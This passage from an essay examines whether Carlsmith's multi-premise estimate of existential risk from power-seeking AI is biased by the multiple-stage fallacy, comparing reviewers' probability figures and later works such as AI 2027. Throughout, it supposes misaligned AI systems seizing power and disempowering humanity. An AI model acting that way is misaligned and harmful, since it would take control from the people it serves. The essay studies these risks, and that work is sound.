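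The last possible correlation comes from how much we trust a forecaster. Carlsmith saw little reason why the difficulty of alignment should depend on when AI arrives or how well governments respond. But if the same person predicted early AI and hard alignment, and AI does arrive early, that person's view of alignment deserves more trust. Timing and difficulty can therefore be correlated in a forecaster's beliefs even if they are unconnected in the world, and the multiplication needs to account for correlations of both kinds.

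Soares also gave a quick illustration of how the number of steps might determine the answer. Someone trying to look reasonably uncertain will stay near 50% on each step, which gives about 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. He observed that Carlsmith's 5% falls between these two figures, close to their geometric mean.

This observation is weak evidence. Carlsmith's six answers run from 40% to 95%, so he wasn't just staying near the middle. Kokotajlo's answers to the same six questions multiply to 44%, and Thorstad's to 0.00002%. The number of steps may lower people's estimates, but it still leaves them a lot of freedom.

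### How large the bias might be

Soares took the three steps in his own estimate from an appendix to Carlsmith's report:

85% × 95% × 95% ≈ 77%.

Soares gives humanity a 23% chance of survival, and 15 percentage points of that come from the possibility that the systems won't be feasible by 2070. If they are feasible by then, he puts the chance of survival at only about 10%. He told Carlsmith that he would give much better odds if AGI came after 2070.

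Soares then tried the six-premise version, suspecting that it would lower his answer. He chose 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%, which multiply to 69%. He took the drop from 77% as a sign that he hadn't fully corrected for the fallacy himself. But he had chosen the figures quickly and to the nearest 5%, which may be enough to explain the drop. Splitting a single 95% into two equal steps without changing the result requires about 97.5% for each, and his rounding left no option between 95% and 100%.

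Kokotajlo's overall estimate is 65%, but his six answers multiply to 44%. In the comments below Carlsmith's collection, he connected the difference with the multiple-stage fallacy. If he kept his 77% on Timelines, his other five answers would have to average about 97% to reach 65%, and they average 89%. If he instead changed only Incentives and Alignment Difficulty, raising them from 90% and 75% to 100% would still give only 64.5%.

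So the gap between 44% and 65% is a substantial inconsistency in his answers. It would be smaller if part of the 65% came from catastrophes outside the six premises, although the questionnaire asked him to leave those out.

Garfinkel's case is more striking because he is one of the optimists. He had expected a couple of percent but got 0.4%, and he thought the number of steps might have biased the result downward, even if the argument does require many things to be true. Carlsmith said he was sympathetic to that possibility too. Garfinkel's gap is much smaller than Kokotajlo's in percentage points but much larger as a ratio, about five compared with 1.5.

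Good Judgment also asked the superforecasters whether multiplying the premises' probabilities gave a significantly different result from estimating the risk directly, and if so in which direction. In the first round, their median direct estimate was about twice the median product, as the critics would expect. Part of this gap came from forecasters who had apparently forgotten to assume the earlier premises when estimating later ones, but that is one of the mistakes that make up the fallacy.

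Applying these ratios to Carlsmith's 5.1% would raise it to 5.7% with Soares's ratio, 7.7% with Kokotajlo's, about 11% with the superforecasters' and about 26% with Garfinkel's. These figures illustrate scale and are not corrected estimates. They also rest on the assumption that the direct estimate is the better one, which Carlsmith disputed. Most of the other reviewers' overall estimates are just their products, as the form requested, so there is nothing to compare.

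### What has to go right

Soares's complaint about direction doesn't depend on anyone making mistakes with conditional probabilities. Carlsmith's argument requires six things to be true for catastrophe, so humanity survives if any one of them is false. Soares thought the real situation was closer to the reverse. As an illustration, he suggested that humanity would need at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem, and researchers who take alignment seriously and are competent at it. Someone trying to be reasonably uncertain might give these 50%, 75% and 60%, so that survival has a probability of

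50% × 75% × 60% = 22.5%.

Soares said these weren't his own numbers. He wanted to show that a cautious-looking list can produce a high risk estimate as easily as a low one. He thought Carlsmith needed to reconcile a list of conditions for catastrophe with a list of conditions for survival.

Carlsmith found the example helpful, but replied that almost everything depends on whether humanity really needs all three. It might survive with less than 20 years, and researchers who aren't especially competent might still solve an easy problem. Suppose survival is certain if all three conditions hold and has a 50% chance otherwise. Its probability is then

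22.5% + 77.5% × 50% ≈ 61%,

almost three times as high.

The multiple-stage fallacy can also affect Soares's list, making survival look too unlikely. Researchers may become more competent in a world with more time to prepare. If the three conditions tend to occur together, the chance of getting all of them could be as high as 50%, the probability of the least likely one. His list is therefore a good check on Carlsmith's, but this is no reason to prefer it.

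Lifland drew his version of the complaint from board games, where players often think about win conditions, positions in the middle of a game from which they would feel confident of winning. He suggested thinking about AI in the same way. The final goal is a future in which aligned systems do a great deal of good and nobody can build a misaligned one that ruins it. A win condition might be a point at which the major developers have agreed to slow down, safer AI tools are used to detect dangerous systems, and researchers use the time to solve alignment.

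He thought that asking only how catastrophe happens leads people to underestimate the number of developers involved. They imagine one system, or one group of systems, and ask whether it will take over. They should also ask how the world gets to a point where no one will deploy such a system. Suppose there are 20 developers and each has a 5% chance of deploying a system that disempowers humanity. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one does so is

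1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

Someone who pictured a typical developer would say 5%. The answer depends heavily on the developers' risks being independent. If all 20 developers used the same methods, so that either every system was dangerous or none was, the answer could still be 5%. But Lifland argues that very high probabilities may be justified, and that people avoid them because such probabilities feel overconfident. That argument doesn't depend on these particular numbers.

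Carlsmith agreed that his report could say more about the need for a state in which nobody deploys such systems. But he considered "win states" in general too broad a subject, because reaching a wonderful future also requires avoiding human misuse of aligned AI, disappointing outcomes without any obvious disaster, and risks unrelated to AI. Lifland accepted that non-AI risks were outside the project, but answered that even someone who cares only about obvious catastrophes needs to know which states are stable enough to prevent them.

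The deadline is another difference between the two questions. A world that reaches 2070 without a catastrophe, but has no reliable way of preventing one in 2071, counts as a success in Carlsmith's calculation but not as a win condition in Lifland's sense. Lifland's estimate of reaching safety and Carlsmith's estimate of catastrophe by 2070 could therefore both be low and both be right.

In a later essay, *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith took up a question close to Lifland's. He distinguishes "avoiding" the problem, by not building superintelligent agents, from "handling" it. A world that avoids the problem has to prevent anyone from ever building such agents, or it will eventually either handle the problem or fail. Even a world that handles it may not be permanently safe if it needs the main benefits of superintelligence and can't get them. The essay comes much closer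 to considering win conditions than the six premises do, but it doesn't give a probability.

The exercise can make people very pessimistic. In a separate online discussion, one commenter proposed taking each hopeful scenario about AI and listing what would still stand between it and lasting safety. The commenter, who put the risk at 80%, thought the list could persuade someone that catastrophe was overwhelmingly likely. Such a list has the same weakness as Soares's three conditions, because humanity may not have to overcome every obstacle, and one solution may overcome several.

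### Routes outside the premises

Lifland's other complaint was that the premises leave out some ways AI could cause a catastrophe, such as people deploying a system that doesn't look attractive. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares was also thinking mostly of unintentional deployment of such systems, along with strange events that would violate some other clause in the premises.

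Carlsmith thought that almost any scenario in which AI takes power and ruins the future would satisfy most of his premises, including those about APS systems, more than a trillion dollars of damage, and disempowerment. He thought the most likely exceptions were scenarios where Incentives or Alignment Difficulty is false, for example if alignment is easy but people get it wrong anyway. He didn't think these exceptions came close to half of the total risk. If they were half, his estimate would be about 10% instead of 5%.

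Carlsmith's actual adjustment was much smaller, a percentage point or two, which would make scenarios outside the premises between 16% and 28% of his total. Lifland's probabilities for the premises multiply to 30%, and he gave 35–40% for any existential catastrophe that comes about through AI, so scenarios outside the premises make up between 14% and 25% of his total. The two disagree greatly about the size of the risk but agree fairly closely on the share of it that the premises miss. Lifland's wider category also includes human misuse, so he may think the premises miss an even smaller share of the danger from power-seeking AI.

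Online critics have also questioned the Incentives premise. One wrote that Carlsmith's 5% allowed only an 80% chance of anyone even trying to build agentic AI. Others pointed out that the premise requires strong incentives to build APS systems, which is a much narrower claim, and the critic accepted the correction. One of those who corrected the critic still thought the report committed the multiple-stage fallacy, because AI could take over without strong incentives to build APS systems. This commenter gave the premise itself 90% or perhaps 95%. Another kind of AI that narrowly misses the definition might be more competitive by the time APS systems are feasible. Raising Carlsmith's 80% to certainty would increase the product of his six probabilities only to 6.4%, so this premise can't be the main reason for a very low figure.

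Anonymous 2 objected that Carlsmith neglects correlations between catastrophe from human misuse of AI and catastrophe from misaligned AI. For example, a war fought with AI weapons might leave governments too weak to stop a misaligned system. A dictator might order a system to seize power for him and then be unable to get it back. Misuse might also prompt the protective controls that Anonymous 2 hoped for.

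These possibilities should affect the probabilities given to Carlsmith's premises, because anyone estimating Disempowerment should consider wars and criminals as well as the AI. The correlation between misuse and misalignment also affects their combined risk. If each had a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe and they were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 9.75%. If the two catastrophes always occurred together, it would be 5%. Carlsmith estimates only one of the two risks, so his argument can't be used to determine which total is closer.

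With so many steps, reviewers may also answer a conditional question as if it were unconditional, as Anonymous 2 seems to have done. This reviewer gave Catastrophe a probability far below 0.1%. Read literally, this means that if misaligned AI permanently disempowered nearly all of humanity, the chance that this was an existential catastrophe would be less than one in a thousand. Even people optimistic about AI systems' values would hardly say that. The reviewer more likely meant that the whole sequence of events was very improbable, which would fit the overall estimate of less than 0.001%.

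This kind of slip can make the product of a reviewer's answers far too low. A reviewer who agreed with Carlsmith about everything but forgot to assume the earlier premises would give, for each step, the chance that everything up to that point happens. The answers would be 65%, 52%, 20.8%, 13.5%, 5.4% and 5.1%. The last answer is already the correct overall probability, but multiplying all six gives about 0.003%, nearly two thousand times too low. A very small product may therefore come from a misunderstanding as well as from great optimism, so it is safest to compare it with the reviewer's overall estimate and written comments.

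### Fewer steps, or different ones

Garfinkel told Open Philanthropy that he would prefer to skip the High-Impact Failures premise and estimate the probability of disempowerment directly. He didn't know what to imagine for the premise's trillion dollars of damage. It could be the destruction of buildings and goods, a financial crash, a pandemic caused by a laboratory leak, costly political unrest, or just a policy that slows economic growth. Some of these would require a much more frightening kind of misalignment than others, so they would be different evidence about whether disempowerment would follow.

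Carlsmith agreed that the premise was ambiguous and raised another problem. AI systems might build a separate economy and expand into space much faster than people could, leaving human institutions behind without damaging anything. Humanity could then lose nearly all its influence over the future even though the High-Impact Failures premise was false.

Dropping the premise probably wouldn't have changed Garfinkel's result much, though. His answers on Timelines, Incentives, Alignment Difficulty and Catastrophe multiply to 2.7%. To get 2% overall, he would have to give about 74% to a single step covering both High-Impact Failures and Disempowerment, but his separate answers to those premises multiply to 15%. If the couple of percent he expected was a better estimate, the bias must also have come from other steps.

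Reviewers disagree about how to divide the argument better. Anonymous 1 wanted a simpler structure, while Nanda wanted an extra step. One commenter on Carlsmith's collection merged the last three premises because separating them hadn't helped their intuitions, even though none of the premises seemed silly. Each of these is a reasonable way for a particular person to think. A separate step is useful if someone knows something specific about it, and Garfinkel had more to say about disempowerment than about the cost of the damage in the step before it.

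### Carlsmith's defence and his reworded arguments

Rob Bensinger, who summarised Soares's replies for publication, raised a related objection when Carlsmith first posted the report. A 5% risk means 95% confidence that no such catastrophe will happen by 2070, but Bensinger thought the world already looked like one where it would. He argued that if the catastrophe was coming, careful study shouldn't leave people highly confident that it wasn't.

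Carlsmith agreed that the multiple-stage fallacy was worth worrying about, but he still favored dividing claims into parts, because someone who estimates the conclusion directly may not notice how many separate things have to happen. In his reply to Soares, he gave the extreme example of predicting that next New Year's Day a shark will eat you while lightning strikes you, shortly after you win the lottery. Treating this as one event and giving it a modest-sounding 5% would be foolish. He thought some arguments really do have many parts, and that the skill is in dividing them where the real uncertainties are. If Trump's talent as a campaigner affects his chances at all six stages of his nomination, the forecaster should make that talent a premise.

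A forecaster who joined the discussion of the report gave some support for dividing a risk into steps. In this forecaster's experience, people tend to overestimate the chance of dramatic events, such as a war after a border incident, and estimating each step between the incident and the war usually lowers the figure. Good forecasters often use this method, though the longest chain this forecaster remembered using had four steps, not six. The forecaster also warned about the opposite mistake of listing several paths to an outcome, finding none of them too improbable, and concluding that the outcome must be very likely.

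Carlsmith also reworded the argument in an appendix. A shorter version, with the three premises Soares used, again gave about 5%. He thought three steps were close to the minimum, because AI has to arrive, alignment has to be a real problem, and people have to fail to solve it. Reasonable people can doubt any of these without doubting the others. He also wrote versions whose premises are about things going well, and these gave about a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe.

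The positive versions can't answer Soares's objection. They negate each premise, and estimating the chance that at least one negation is true is the same calculation in reverse. In the example with hard and easy worlds, someone who multiplies four answers of 50% repeats the original mistake and puts the chance that at least one premise is false at 94% instead of 67%. Carlsmith told Soares that he had written these versions mainly to see whether people who consider it a virtue to be sceptical of any claim would still give low probabilities when the claims were that things would go well.

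The shorter version is a better test in principle, since fewer steps leave less room for the bias. But Carlsmith wrote it when he already knew the result of his six-premise estimate. Grouping his original figures into three steps gives roughly 65%, 32% and 25%, which again multiply to about 5%. Anyone who wanted to be consistent would choose numbers close to these. The agreement between his two estimates therefore shows that he was consistent, but not that his original beliefs were free of bias.

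A stronger test would use people who hadn't yet made an estimate. One group could answer the six questions, another the three, and another only the question about the conclusion. If the first group gave much lower figures than the others, the number of steps would be the likely reason, but the experiment wouldn't show which group's answer was closest to the truth.

Carlsmith's other defence was that he had called his figure a lower bound. This answers the objection about catastrophes outside the premises fairly well, because adding them can only increase the total. It doesn't help if his probabilities for the premises are too low. In that case 5% would still be below the true risk, but the gap could be far more than a percentage point or two, and the reader couldn't tell how large it was.

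Carlsmith thought he and Soares disagreed mainly about substance rather than method. He gave more weight than Soares did to hopeful possibilities for many variables, including how easy alignment is, how fast AI improves and how competent civilisation will be. Soares was above 90% on many steps where Carlsmith had serious doubts, and those doubts compound across the steps. This seems right, because when both used the same three-step version, which removes most of the difference in method, Carlsmith still got 5% and Soares 77%.

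### Later versions of the dispute

Soares has since moved further from estimates with separate steps. In 2025 he and Yudkowsky published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. They compare this to a chess game between a human and a very strong program, where it is easy to predict that the human will lose even though nobody can predict the program's moves. They think people can likewise be confident about the outcome of building superintelligence without knowing the steps that lead to it.

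This directly challenges multiplying probabilities for each stage, and the chess example is a good one. Someone who estimated the chance of every move that leads to checkmate would give the program an absurdly low chance of winning. But the example assumes that the program is trying to beat the human and is much better at the game. Alignment Difficulty and Disempowerment address whether AI systems will have goals opposed to ours and whether they will be strong enough to defeat people who have AI tools of their own. Someone who doubts either point can accept the chess example and still reject the book's conclusion. The book's claim is also conditional on someone building superintelligence, so it doesn't replace an estimate for Timelines.

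Lifland took a different approach in *AI 2027* (2025), a detailed scenario he wrote with Kokotajlo and others about how AI might develop over the next few years. It has two endings, one in which developers keep racing and AI kills nearly everyone, and another in which they slow down and humans keep control of the systems. This is closer to what he had asked of Carlsmith, because it shows one possible path to safety and what people have to do to reach it. But a story this detailed is very unlikely to come true exactly as written, and two endings don't show how likely each kind of outcome is. To estimate that, someone still has to decide which details matter and put probabilities on them.
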